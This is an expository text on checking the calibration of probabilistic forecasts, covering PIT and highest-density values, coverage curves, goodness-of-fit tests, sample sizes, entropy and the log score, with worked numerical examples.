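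The central 90% interval runs from −4.28 to 4.28 and includes the whole valley between the peaks. The 90% highest-density region leaves the valley out. It consists of two pieces, from −4.64 to −1.36 and from 1.36 to 4.64, with a total length of 6.6, compared with 8.6 for the central interval.

Suppose the analyst makes many forecasts like this, and the price changes actually follow N(0, 1). Then 82% of the PIT values fall between 0.475 and 0.525, so the histogram has a tall spike in the middle, as it would if the forecasts were too wide. The central 90% intervals cover nearly every outcome, but the 90% highest-density regions cover only 18%. Narrowing the two peaks in response to the histogram would make the forecasts worse.

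Forecasts often have two peaks when the evidence fits two different answers. *Conditional Density Estimation Tools in Python and R* (Dalmasso, Pospisil and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a galaxy's redshift, a measure of its distance. Astronomers usually have to infer redshift from the galaxy's colours, and widely different redshifts can produce the same colours. A good distribution then has separate peaks, and a value between them can be as implausible as one far from both.

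### Neither check implies the other

The share-price example might suggest that HPD values are simply the better check, but they miss errors that PIT values catch.

Suppose a builder states N(0, 1) for the cost overrun of every project, in units of $10,000, but every project goes over budget, by the absolute value of a standard normal number. The HPD value depends only on the overrun's distance from zero, which has the same distribution as it would under N(0, 1). The HPD values are therefore uniform, and the 90% regions cover 90% of the outcomes. However much data there is, HPD values alone will not reveal that the builder has put half the probability on coming in under budget, which never happens. The error does show in the PIT values, which all exceed 0.5.

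Harrison and colleagues point out that the joint check can miss errors because moving an outcome to another point of equal density leaves its HPD value unchanged. In two dimensions, one could slide every outcome of a circular normal distribution around its circle until all of them lay on the positive half of one axis, and the joint check would still pass. Separate checks on each axis would catch that error. However, Harrison and colleagues also construct a density that passes both kinds of check, by multiplying the circular normal density by 1 + sin(πx) sin(πy). The factor adds bumps and hollows that cancel around every circle and along both axes. The joint check still passed with 100,000 points from this density. They detected the error by cutting the density into flat steps and checking whether the points spread evenly within each step. That method needs many outcomes from one stated distribution,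 whereas a forecaster usually gets one outcome per distribution.

HPD values also cannot distinguish a forecast that is too narrow from one that is in the wrong place, as Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues (2021) warn in *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms*. Harrison and colleagues encountered this problem when they inserted 918 simulated galaxy clusters into real sky maps from the Planck satellite and estimated each cluster's size and signal strength. For clusters whose outer parts differed from what the analysis assumed, too many HPD values lay near 1, much as if the regions were about 30% too small. The cause turned out to be estimates centred about 10% too low.

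The opposite failure, uniform PIT values with wrong highest-density regions, requires forecasts of more than one shape. Suppose a reservoir manager forecasts the monthly change in water level. Half the months are wet, and for these the manager forecasts a rise that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 metre. For dry months the manager forecasts a fall that follows the mirror image of that distribution. The actual changes tend to be larger than forecast in both seasons. Each is distributed like the larger, in size, of two draws from the stated distribution, so the changes average 1.5 metres in size.

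In wet months the PIT values lean towards 1, with density 2u. In dry months large falls are low values, so the PIT values lean towards 0, with density 2 − 2u. Half of each adds up to

½ × 2u + ½ × (2 − 2u) = 1,

and the pooled histogram is perfectly flat. The central 90% intervals also cover exactly 90%, since 0.95² − 0.05² = 0.90.

The stated density is highest at no change in both seasons, so the HPD value h equals the PIT value u in wet months and 1 − u in dry ones. In both seasons, h has density 2h. The probability that h is at most 0.9 is therefore 0.9², so the 90% highest-density regions cover 81% of the outcomes, and the 50% regions cover only 25%. The manager is overconfident in every month, which separate PIT histograms for wet and dry months would show but the pooled histogram does not.

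### Flat densities

The commuter's forecast gives every possible arrival time the same density, so h = 0 no matter when the bus comes. Harrison and colleagues also count points exactly as dense as the truth, which makes h = 1 every time. So perfect forecasts look as conservative as possible under the first convention and as overconfident as possible under the second.

The remedy is to break ties at random, as for days without rain:

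h = P(f(Y′) > f(y)) + V × P(f(Y′) = f(y)),

where V is a random number between 0 and 1. With draws, this means giving the truth a random place among the draws that tie with it.

Ties are common because people often state distributions as probabilities for a few ranges. Say an economist gives probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% to five inflation ranges, each one percentage point wide, and inflation lands in the second. The middle range is denser and has 40% of the probability. The second and fourth ranges are equally dense and have another 40% between them, so the HPD value is a random number between 0.4 and 0.8.

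Random tie-breaking makes HPD values uniform for a calibrated forecaster, but under a flat density the values still don't show where in the range the outcomes fall. If the commuter's buses always came within the first five minutes, the HPD values would be uniform random numbers and the forecasts would look calibrated, even though the PIT values would all lie below 0.25.

### Income and log income

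A density is probability per unit, so a nonlinear change of variable, such as taking logarithms, can change which points are densest. Suppose a forecaster states that the logarithm of a person's income is normal, with a standard deviation of 0.8 and a median income of $30,000. HPD values can be computed from the density of log income or the density of income in dollars, and both densities describe the same forecast.

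| True income | PIT value | HPD value, log income | HPD value, dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,060 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| $30,000 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| $148,600 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Highest-density regions generally carry over to a new scale only under changes like pounds to dollars or Celsius to Fahrenheit, which *Bayesian prediction regions and density estimation with type-2 censored data* (2024) calls affine linear. Taking logs of incomes can change the region, because low incomes are close together in dollars but far apart in logs, so their density is high on one scale and low on the other. PIT values don't change, because taking logs keeps incomes in the same order. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) warns against rejecting a value merely because it falls outside a highest-density region, and the first row of the table gives one good reason.

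HPD values from a correct forecast are uniform on any scale, but when the forecast is wrong, the choice of scale can reverse the result of the check. If the true median is $20,100 and everything else in the forecast is right, the 90% regions for log income cover 86% of people and the 90% regions for dollars cover 96%, so the same forecaster is overconfident on the log scale and conservative on the dollar scale. The log region runs from about $8,000 to $112,000 and the dollar region from about $3,000 to $84,000. The dollar region covers more people because it extends lower and incomes are lower than forecast.

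The simplest protection is to fix the scale before seeing any results, ideally the one on which people will use the forecast. For Bayesian analyses, Harrison and colleagues suggest measuring density relative to the Jeffreys measure, which comes from the statistical model and changes with the scale. They conclude that the result then doesn't depend on the scale if the priors are non-informative. With informative priors, they advise looking at each important scale separately.

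### When there is no density to evaluate

Weather ensembles and many generative models produce draws but no formula for f, so f must be estimated from the draws. Such estimates are least accurate where the density is low, as Hyndman and Frazier note, and that is where HPD values should reveal overconfidence.

Assuming a normal shape makes the estimate steadier but doesn't solve the problem. *Fair Box ordinate transform for forecasts following a multivariate Gaussian law* (Baran and Leutbecher, 2025) reports that the transform is unreliable for ensembles of moderate size, even when their members do come from a normal distribution. The fitted centre and spread differ from the true ones by chance, which on balance makes the outcome look further out than it is. For two quantities, the effect can be calculated exactly. With a perfect ensemble of 10 members, the fitted 90% region covers only 78%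 of outcomes, and with 50 members it covers 88%. A perfect ensemble can therefore fail the check just because it is small.

Outcomes can also be ranked by measures other than density. Knüppel and colleagues show that any rule that turns a forecast and an outcome into one number works, because the PIT value of that number is uniform if the forecast is right. Some rules, such as those based on the distance between the outcome and draws from the forecast, do not require a density.

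## Reading the cumulative curve of tail values

A histogram can show whether tail values are uniform, but the result depends on the bins. Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, drew two histograms of the same 250 values. With 20 bins, every bar stayed inside its 95% limits, but with 50 bins, at least one did not. A cumulative curve needs no bins, and it gives the coverage at every level.

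### Building the curve

The tail curve, G(p), is the share of cases with a tail value of p or less. Suppose the engineer has now finished ten repairs, including the 17-week one with its tail value of 0.51. The curve then rises by one tenth at each of the ten tail values.

| Tail value | Height of the tail curve | Gap above the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.26 |
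| 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.22 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| 0.34 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| 0.51 | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.12 |

The curve is flat between steps. A share p of uniform tail values should lie at or below p, so the reference is the diagonal, whose height at p is p. At p = 0.10 the engineer's curve is at 0.4. The engineer gave a 10% probability to outcomes that far out, but four of the ten repairs ended there. That looks overconfident, although with only ten cases it could be bad luck.

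### The curve for the three forecasters

In the normal example, the outcome differs from m by a number Z that follows N(0, 1), so a forecaster who states standard deviation s gets the tail value 2[1 − Φ(|Z|/s)]. This is at most p exactly when |Z| is at least s × z, where z is the distance from zero that a standard normal number exceeds with probability p (1.645 for p = 0.10). Therefore

G(p) = 2[1 − Φ(s × z)].

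| Stated standard deviation | G(0.01) | G(0.10) | G(0.50) | G(0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.0000003 | 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

The curve for the forecaster who states 0.5 rises steeply at the left and stays above the diagonal throughout. Outcomes land in this forecaster's outermost 1% of probability twenty times as often as they should. The curve for the forecaster who states 2 stays near the bottom edge at first and catches up with the diagonal only at the right, because almost no outcomes fall in the tails.

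Like the HPD values, the tail curve doesn't show whether the regions are too narrow or in the wrong place, but the PIT histogram does. For example, if the true standard deviation is 1, a forecaster who states 0.9 with the right centre has nearly the same tail curve as one who states 1 but centres every forecast 0.5 too high. The curves stand at 0.139 and 0.142 at p = 0.10, and they stay within one percentage point of each other everywhere.

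### Coverage curves and which way is up

The truth lies inside the highest-density region at level c when its tail value is at least 1 − c. So, ignoring ties,

coverage at level c = 1 − G(1 − c).

For the forecaster who states 0.5, G(0.10) = 0.41, so the 90% regions have 59% coverage, as in the earlier table. Plotting coverage against level gives the coverage curve, which is the tail curve rotated 180° about the centre of the square. The gap from the diagonal keeps its size but changes sign, so an overconfident forecaster's coverage curve lies below the diagonal.

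Most recent papers plot coverage, including Hermans and colleagues' paper and *Uncertainty calibration in Bayesian M/EEG source imaging* (2026), which is about locating brain activity from recordings made outside the head. Harrison and colleagues plot the cumulative curve of HPD values, which is the same as coverage. Säilynoja and colleagues plot PIT values, where a curve below the diagonal means only that outcomes tend to be higher than forecast.

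| Values on the curve | Overconfident (too narrow) | Conservative (too wide) |
|---|---|---|
| Tail values | above the diagonal | below |
| HPD values, or coverage | below | above |
| PIT values | above on the left, below on the right | the reverse |

The Python toolkit sbi, which Hermans and colleagues used for most of their methods, can produce either of the first two curves from the same data. Its checking function counts how many draws from the stated distribution score lower than the truth on a ranking function that the user supplies. sbi's guide, *How to run expected coverage*, uses minus the log density. The function then counts the draws with higher density than the truth, which gives HPD values, and the guide correctly states that a curve below the diagonal means overconfidence. But the notes in sbi's source code specify the log density itself, so the function counts the draws with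 lower density and gives tail values. Anyone who follows those notes and then uses the guide to read the plot will mistake overconfidence for underconfidence, and vice versa.

The printed algorithm in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) has the same problem. In the terms used here, the paper's Lemma 1 correctly gives the coverage of the level-c regions as the share of cases with a tail value of at least 1 − c. Algorithm 1 also computes tail values, by counting the draws with lower density than the truth, but it then reports the share of cases with a tail value below c, which is the height of the tail curve at c.

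Both formulas give c for a calibrated forecaster, so a test on a correct forecast wouldn't expose the mismatch. At the 90% level, Lemma 1 gives 59% for the forecaster who states 0.5 and 99.9% for the one who states 2, while Algorithm 1 gives 95% and 80%. Taken literally, the algorithm makes the overconfident forecaster look conservative and vice versa. Counting the draws with higher density instead of those with lower density fixes the algorithm. The code behind the paper's plots may well not have this error, since its second algorithm, for a different kind of region, is consistent.

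The easiest protection is to run a deliberately narrow forecast through the same code and see which way the curve bends.

### A curve that crosses the diagonal

Like the forecaster with the flat distribution, one who states a normal distribution can be conservative at some levels and overconfident at others. Suppose the outcomes follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has much fatter tails than a normal, and the forecaster states a normal distribution with the right centre and the right variance, which is 3. If z is the normal multiplier for a region (1.645 at the 90% level), the coverage works out as

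(2/π) × [z/(1 + z²) + arctan z].

| Nominal level | Coverage | Outcomes outside | Outcomes expected outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.3% | 32.7% | 50% |
| 90% | 93.5% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 95% | 95.7% | 4.3% | 5% |
| 99% | 97.9% | 2.1% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The coverage curve starts above the diagonal and crosses it at a level of about 96.4%. A few extreme outcomes account for much of the t distribution's variance, so a normal forecast with the same variance is too wide for ordinary outcomes and too narrow for extreme ones. This forecaster would look slightly conservative in a check at 90%, or even 95%, but a bank that holds reserves against the 99.9% region would exhaust them eleven times as often as planned.

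Fixing such a curve requires a distribution with a different shape, not just a different width. Widening the forecasts improves the far tails but makes the middle worse.

The curve can also cross the diagonal when the stated distribution's only fault is its width. Lemos and colleagues propose ranking draws by their distance from a randomly placed point instead of by density. When the stated distribution is too narrow, the truth tends to be either nearer to that point than almost all the draws or farther away than almost all of them. The coverage curve then lies above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high ones, as in the t example.

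### How far chance can move the curve

If a forecaster is calibrated, the number of hits in n independent cases at a single level c, chosen in advance, follows a binomial distribution, so observed coverage has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/n). With 100 cases, the standard error is 5 percentage points at the 50% level, 3 at the 90% level and about 1 at the 99% level.

Testing coverage at more levels raises the risk of a false alarm. Valentin calculates that at least one of ten independent tests at the 5% level would reject a calibrated forecaster about 40% of the time. Tests at different levels use the same cases, so they are not independent. For a calibrated forecaster, observed coverage at 50% and at 55% has a correlation of 0.90, against 0.11 for coverage at 10% and 90%. The false alarm rate is therefore below 40%, but still far above 5%. Dividing the 5% among the ten tests, known as the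 Bonferroni correction, keeps the overall rate at or below 5%, but it ignores the correlation and so misses real errors more often than necessary.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks the whole curve at once. Its statistic D is the largest vertical gap between the curve and the diagonal. For a calibrated forecaster, D exceeds about 1.36/√n only 5% of the time, whatever the shapes of the stated distributions. This threshold is 0.136 with 100 cases and 0.043 with 1,000. One can draw a band extending this distance above and below the diagonal and reject calibration if the curve leaves it anywhere.

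The band has the same width everywhere, but chance moves the curve much less near its ends than in the middle. With 100 cases, a gap of 0.136 is about 2.7 standard errors at p = 0.5 and nearly 14 at p = 0.01. A forecaster could have 18 of 100 outcomes in the outermost 5% and stay within the band, although a calibrated forecaster would have that many less than once in 100,000 times. Harrison and colleagues point out this weakness. It is a problem here because true values far out in the tails appear at the left end of the tail curve.

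The Anderson-Darling and Kuiper tests are two alternatives. The Anderson-Darling test corrects for the smaller chance variation near the ends of the curve. In its usual form, it averages the squared gaps after dividing each by p(1 − p), so a gap near an end counts for more than an equal gap in the middle. The Kuiper test adds the largest gap above the diagonal to the largest gap below it.

The choice of test changes the result for the engineer's ten repairs. The largest gap is 0.38, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.08, so the engineer passes at the 5% level. The Anderson-Darling test gives a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02 because of the very small tail values. The Kuiper test gives 0.39. It is a poor choice for tail values, although Harrison and colleagues credit it with equal sensitivity at all values, because ordinary overconfidence puts the whole gap on one side. It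 suits PIT values better, since a forecast that is too narrow produces a gap on each side.

Four of the ten outcomes missed the 90% regions. A calibrated forecaster would have at least four misses only 1.3% of the time, but that figure is valid only if the 90% level was chosen before seeing the curve. The tests for the whole curve exist to prevent the mistake of picking a level afterwards and treating it as if it had been chosen beforehand.

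Säilynoja and colleagues offer a band that is narrower at the ends. They distinguish pointwise limits, which hold a calibrated forecaster's curve 95% of the time at each single level, from simultaneous limits, which hold the whole curve 95% of the time. Their simulation method turns one into the other:

1. Simulate many uniform samples of size n and compute each one's cumulative curve on a grid of levels.
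2. For each simulated curve, find the level where it strays furthest by the binomial distribution, and record how improbable that is.
3. Take the 5th percentile of the recorded probabilities.
4. Draw binomial limits at every level using that stricter probability in place of 5%.

The limits come from the binomial distribution at each level, so they narrow towards the ends, where chance variation is smaller. With large samples, the band becomes too thin to see beside the diagonal. Säilynoja and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the difference between the curve and the diagonal, which turns the diagonal into a flat line.

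### How many cases it takes

Suppose a forecaster in the normal example states a standard deviation of 0.9, which is 10% too small. The 90% regions then cover 2Φ(1.645 × 0.9) − 1 = 86.1% of outcomes. To detect that shortfall at the 90% level with a two-sided 5% test, and succeed 80% of the time, takes

n = [(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.861 × 0.139)) / (0.9 − 0.861)]²,

which is roughly 500 independent cases. With 500 cases, a calibrated forecaster expects 50 misses, give or take 7, and this one expects 69. The choice of 90% is a fairly good one. The same calculation gives about 670 cases for the 68% regions and 900 for the 99% regions.

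Testing the whole curve takes more cases. The largest true gap between this forecaster's tail curve and the diagonal is 0.051, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov band is wider than that until there are about 710 cases. For the PIT values of the same forecasts, the largest gap is half that size on each side of the diagonal, and the band is wider than the gap until there are about 2,800 cases. This is a good reason to test tail values or folded PIT values when the concern is whether the distributions have the right width.

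For the normal forecaster with Student t outcomes, the overconfident gap never exceeds 0.012. A one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for overconfidence needs about 11,000 cases before its band is that narrow. Counting misses of the 99% regions takes far fewer cases. In 1,000 cases, a calibrated forecaster should have 10 misses, give or take 3, and this forecaster averages 21.

Test cases are easiest to get by simulation, but the number researchers simulate varies widely. The sbi guide suggests about 200, which gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points at the 90% level. Hermans and colleagues used at least 5,000 for methods that learn to handle any dataset, where each extra case takes little computation, and 300 for methods that must be rerun from the start for each case. Harrison and colleagues estimated how many cases it takes to detect that a two-dimensional normal forecast is rotated,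 testing one axis at a time. Detecting a 30-degree rotation takes about 130 cases on either axis, while detecting a 5-degree rotation takes about 2,500 on one axis and 17,000 on the other.

With enough cases, every real forecaster fails the check. A standard deviation that is 1% too small lowers the coverage of the 90% regions to 89.7%, which hardly matters in practice, but about 60,000 cases would usually be enough to detect it. Valentin therefore has an engineer set a tolerance in advance, typically between 1 and 5 percentage points. The check then rejects a forecaster only if coverage at some level falls short by more than the tolerance plus the one-sided band, 1.22/√n.

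This rule stops large samples from rejecting adequate forecasters, but I think Valentin is wrong to describe it as a kind of equivalence test that could go into a safety case. An equivalence test requires evidence that the shortfall is smaller than the tolerance, whereas this rule passes a forecaster unless there is evidence that the shortfall is larger. With ten cases and a tolerance of 2 points, the rule allows a shortfall of 0.41, so the engineer whose 90% regions missed four repairs out of ten would pass. A safety case needs an equivalence test, which means subtracting the band from the tolerance instead of adding it. With a tolerance of 5 points, even a perfect forecaster would then need more than 600 cases to pass.

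### Checking while the cases come in

All these sample sizes assume that n is fixed in advance. But forecasts often resolve one at a time, and it is natural to check the curve after each one. A calibrated forecaster who faces a 5% test after every new case will almost surely fail one eventually.

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) avoids this with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecaster is calibrated. It is like the payoff of a one-dollar bet against calibration at fair odds. If the observer reinvests the winnings, the payoffs multiply. For a calibrated forecaster, the total then has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, so the observer can stop and reject calibration as soon as it does.

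A bet that the 90% regions miss 14% of the time multiplies the stake by 0.14/0.10 = 1.4 after each miss and by 0.86/0.90 = 0.956 after each hit. If the forecaster is calibrated, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 1.4 + 0.9 × 0.956 = 1. Against the forecaster who states 0.9, the stake grows by about 0.75% per case and passes 20 times its starting value after roughly 400 cases on average, though some runs take much longer. The bet does well here because 14% is very close to this forecaster's actual miss rate. It would lose money against a conservative forecaster.

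### Scores that summarise the curve

Papers that compare many forecasters often reduce each curve to one number. The mean absolute calibration error is the average distance between coverage and nominal level over a grid of levels. The miscalibration area is the area between the coverage curve and the diagonal, and it nearly equals the mean absolute calibration error if the grid is fine. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) gives formulas for this area and for a version with squared gaps, which penalises a few large gaps more than many small ones.

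In the normal example, the area for a forecaster who states s is |(2/π) arctan(s) − ½|. It is 0.033 for s = 0.9 and 0.205 for both s = 0.5 and s = 2, so the area alone does not distinguish a forecaster whose 90% regions miss 41% of outcomes from one whose regions miss one in a thousand. *Supervised Distributional Reduction via Optimal Transport and Dependence Maximization* (2026) shows why the curve is worth printing as well. Its new prediction method has about the same miscalibration area as several competitors, but its coverage curves lie above the diagonal throughout, while two rival methods are overconfident at some levels on two of the three datasets.

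The signed area, coverage minus nominal level, also shows the direction of the miscalibration. It equals the mean tail value minus one half, so it can be computed without the curve. The engineer's ten tail values average 0.294, which gives −0.206, almost exactly the long-run figure for the forecaster who states 0.5. But positive and negative gaps can cancel. If half the tail values were near 0 and half near 1, the signed area would be near zero despite the poor calibration.

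*Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) warns that the area also fails to distinguish errors in spread from errors in shape. The normal forecaster with Student t outcomes states the right variance but gets an area of 0.107, the same as a forecaster with normal outcomes who states a standard deviation 40% too large. The first forecaster is overconfident at levels above 96.4%, but those levels contribute only about 0.25% of its area, so anyone concerned with rare events should check the 99% level directly.

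Scores based on absolute gaps are also too high in small samples, because chance moves the curve off the diagonal even for a calibrated forecaster. The expected area from chance alone is about 0.31/√n, or 0.031 with 100 cases. That is nearly the long-run area of the forecaster who states 0.9, so a score of 0.03 from 100 cases is little evidence of miscalibration. Comparing scores from samples of different sizes is even less reliable, because the smaller sample tends to look less calibrated even when calibration is the same. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) corrects the same bias for models that predict risks, using the estimated error at each point of a fitted calibration curve and its variance.

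## Why good calibration does not mean low entropy

In the normal example, the ideal forecaster knows m, and the outcome differs from m only by chance. A second forecaster does not know m and has only a long record of past outcomes. Those outcomes follow N(0, 2), because m and the chance part each have variance 1 and the variances add. The second forecaster therefore states N(0, 2) every time. This is a climatological forecast, which uses the long-run distribution of outcomes and no information about the individual case.

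The climatological forecaster passes every check described so far. The outcomes follow its forecast distribution, N(0, 2), so the PIT values and tail values are uniform, and the regions have their nominal coverage at every level. But it gives the same forecast on a day when m is 2, when the outcome has a 98% chance of being positive, as on a day when m is −2, when that chance is 2%.

A vague forecast is not necessarily calibrated. A forecast that always states a huge interval is conservative, not calibrated, although *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says it can be perfectly calibrated because the truth almost always falls inside. The climatological forecaster passes because N(0, 2) exactly matches the long-run spread of the outcomes. A forecaster who always stated N(0, 4) would fail.

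### Entropy and sharpness

The entropy of a stated density f is

H = −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx,

which is the average of −ln f(x) over random draws from the forecast itself. A concentrated distribution has a high density where its own draws fall, so its entropy is low. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A normal distribution with standard deviation s has an entropy of 1.42 + ln s, which gives 0.73 nats for the forecaster who states 0.5, 1.42 for the ideal forecaster, 2.11 for the one who states 2, and 1.77 for the climatological forecaster.

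For a continuous quantity, entropy depends on the units. The engineer's repair forecast has an entropy of 2.53 nats in weeks and −1.42 nats in years, so zero has no special meaning and negative values are normal. The difference in entropy between two forecasts of the same quantity does not depend on the units, because changing them shifts both entropies by the same amount.

Taking logs can change the difference in entropy between two forecasts. The earlier forecast of log income had a median of $30,000. If we move it to the true median of $20,100, its entropy stays the same on the log scale but falls by 0.40 nats in dollars. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) lists this dependence on units as a drawback of entropy and proposes a measure based on the Gini method, which economists use to measure inequality.

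Sharpness is how concentrated the stated distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. People measure it by entropy, interval width or variance, and these can disagree. The analyst's share-price forecast, with peaks at −3 and 3, has a standard deviation of 3.16. Its entropy is 2.11 nats, the same as that of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, because the forecast almost rules out values between the peaks. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) expresses reservations about variance as a measure of sharpness, and one good reason to share them is that variance doesn't reflect this gap. Entropy, however, doesn't reflect how far apart the peaks are. Moving them to −30 and 30 leaves it at 2.11 nats, though the difference would matter to a shareholder.

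### Why either can occur without the other

Calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes, so the same forecasts could be calibrated against one set of outcomes and overconfident against another. Entropy measures sharpness, which depends only on the forecasts. Anyone can calculate a forecast's entropy before the outcome is known, so entropy can't show whether the forecast is calibrated.

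Calibration checks can't measure entropy, because hits and PIT values don't record how wide a distribution is. The ideal forecaster's 90% region is 3.29 wide and the climatological forecaster's is 4.65 wide, but an outcome inside either region counts as one hit.

In the normal example, the forecaster who states 0.5 is sharper than the ideal forecaster but overconfident, while the climatological forecaster is calibrated but less sharp. Sharpness also does not depend on where a forecast is centred. *An Interval-Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2026) notes that normal forecasts with equal variances and different medians have equally wide intervals at every level. The sign-reversed forecaster in Pohle (2020), *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, is an extreme case, who knows m but states N(−m, 1). These forecasts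 are as sharp as the ideal ones, but their 90% regions cover 54% of outcomes.

### The log score

To rank forecasters, we need a measure that depends on both properties. The log score is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the true value,

S = −ln f(y),

and lower is better. A forecaster can earn a low score only by concentrating probability in the right place.

The log score is proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the distribution they believe. If the outcome follows g and the forecaster states f, the expected score is the entropy of g plus the average of ln(g/f) over draws from g. That average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of f from g, which is never negative and is zero only when f equals g. Stating g therefore gives the lowest expected score.

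In the normal example, a forecaster who knows m and states a standard deviation of s has an expected score of 0.92 + ln s + 1/(2s²), where lower is better. Narrowing the distribution lowers ln s but raises 1/(2s²), because outcomes then fall further from m relative to s.

| Forecaster | Mean entropy | Expected log score | Coverage of 90% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows m, states 0.5 | 0.73 | 2.23 | 59% |
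| Knows m, states 1 (ideal) | 1.42 | 1.42 | 90% |
| Knows m, states 2 | 2.11 | 1.74 | 99.9% |
| Climatological | 1.77 | 1.77 | 90% |
| Sign-reversed | 1.42 | 3.42 | 54% |

The forecaster with the lowest entropy scores worse than everyone except the sign-reversed forecaster. The forecaster who states a standard deviation of 2 is badly conservative and has the highest entropy in the table, yet narrowly beats the calibrated climatological forecaster, because knowing m improves the score slightly more than the excess width worsens it. A forecaster who knows m beats the climatological forecaster with any stated standard deviation between 0.61 and 2.08. At 0.61, the 90% regions cover only 69% of outcomes. A user who chose forecasters by coverage alone would reject that forecaster and keep the climatological one, who scores no better.

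### When the score equals the entropy

The ideal and climatological forecasters have scores equal to their entropies because both are auto-calibrated, meaning that among all cases where a forecaster states a given distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. The climatological forecaster meets this condition easily because it always states the same distribution.

If a forecaster is auto-calibrated, the outcomes in the cases where it stated a density f are draws from f. The expected log score in those cases is therefore the average of −ln f(y) over draws from f, which is the entropy of f. This holds for every f the forecaster states, so its expected log score overall equals the mean entropy of its forecasts.

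The gap between the two forecasters is 1.77 − 1.42 = 0.35 nats, or exactly ½ ln 2 (half a bit). This is the information about the outcome that m contains and the climatological forecaster lacks. The ideal forecaster typically gives the outcome about 1.41 times the density that the climatological forecaster does. These factors multiply, so over 100 cases the product of the ideal forecaster's densities is typically about 10¹⁵ times larger. After only 17 cases, the expected difference in average score is already twice its standard error. PIT values and coverage would not separate the two forecasters, however many cases were used.

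Comparing the mean score with the mean entropy is also a rough check of calibration. The score is 1.5 above the entropy for the forecaster who states 0.5 and 0.375 below it for the one who states 2. Overconfident forecasters expect better scores than they get, and conservative ones expect worse. Equal values don't prove calibration, since errors in different cases can cancel.

### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

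An average score can be poor because the forecaster knows little or because the forecaster uses good information badly. A standard formula separates the two:

expected score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score of the climatological forecast, 1.77 in the normal example, and is the same for every forecaster. The other two terms use hypothetical corrected forecasts, which replace each stated distribution with the distribution that outcomes actually follow when the forecaster states the original. Discrimination, which Pohle and most meteorologists call resolution, is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the climatological one. Miscalibration is how much worse the original forecasts score than the corrected ones.

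Meteorologists first used such a formula in the 1970s for yes-or-no events such as rain. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extended it to every strictly proper score, meaning one whose expected value is lowest only when the forecast is the true distribution. Pohle extended it to all types of forecast, including single numbers.

All the forecasters in the table who know m have a discrimination of 0.35, because correcting their forecasts would turn each into the ideal forecast. Miscalibration is 0.81 for the forecaster who states a standard deviation of 0.5, 0.32 for the one who states 2, and 2.00 for the sign-reversed forecaster. The climatological forecaster has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination. The sign-reversed forecasts are therefore the worst in the table to use uncorrected, but they are among the most informative, because a user who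 noticed the error could reverse the sign.

Pohle adds a more realistic forecaster, who sees m only through random noise, ignores the noise and states a standard deviation of 1. If the noise has a variance of ½, the expected score is 1.67. Reduced discrimination accounts for 0.14 of the loss relative to the ideal forecaster, and miscalibration for 0.11. Allowing for the noise would remove the miscalibration and bring the score to 1.56, but it would also make the forecast less sharp, raising its entropy from 1.42 to 1.56. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) describes this tension more generally, stating that more informative predictions are harder to calibrate.

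Even without the correction, the noisy forecaster scores better than the climatological one, although its 90% regions cover only 82% of outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports calibration alongside scores for its AI weather forecasts because a forecast can score well by gaining sharpness at the expense of calibration.

The formula also limits the entropy an auto-calibrated forecaster can have. Mean entropy for such a forecaster equals uncertainty minus discrimination, and discrimination can't be negative. In the normal example, a forecaster who knows at most m must therefore have a mean entropy between 1.42 and 1.77 to be auto-calibrated. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) describes successive levels of information, each of which lowers the remaining entropy. In the normal example, seeing m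 through noise lowers it from 1.77 to 1.56, and seeing m exactly lowers it to 1.42. An auto-calibrated forecaster could go lower only by foreseeing the chance part of the outcome.

The best possible forecast sometimes has high entropy. Suppose each month's inflation, measured from its long-run average, is 0.8 times the previous month's value plus a random shock. By Pohle's formula, an ideal forecast h months ahead explains a share 0.8²ʰ of the variance, which is 64% at one month, 17% at four months and 3% at eight. The ideal forecaster is calibrated at every horizon, and its eight-month forecast is nearly the climatological distribution because past inflation provides so little information that far ahead.

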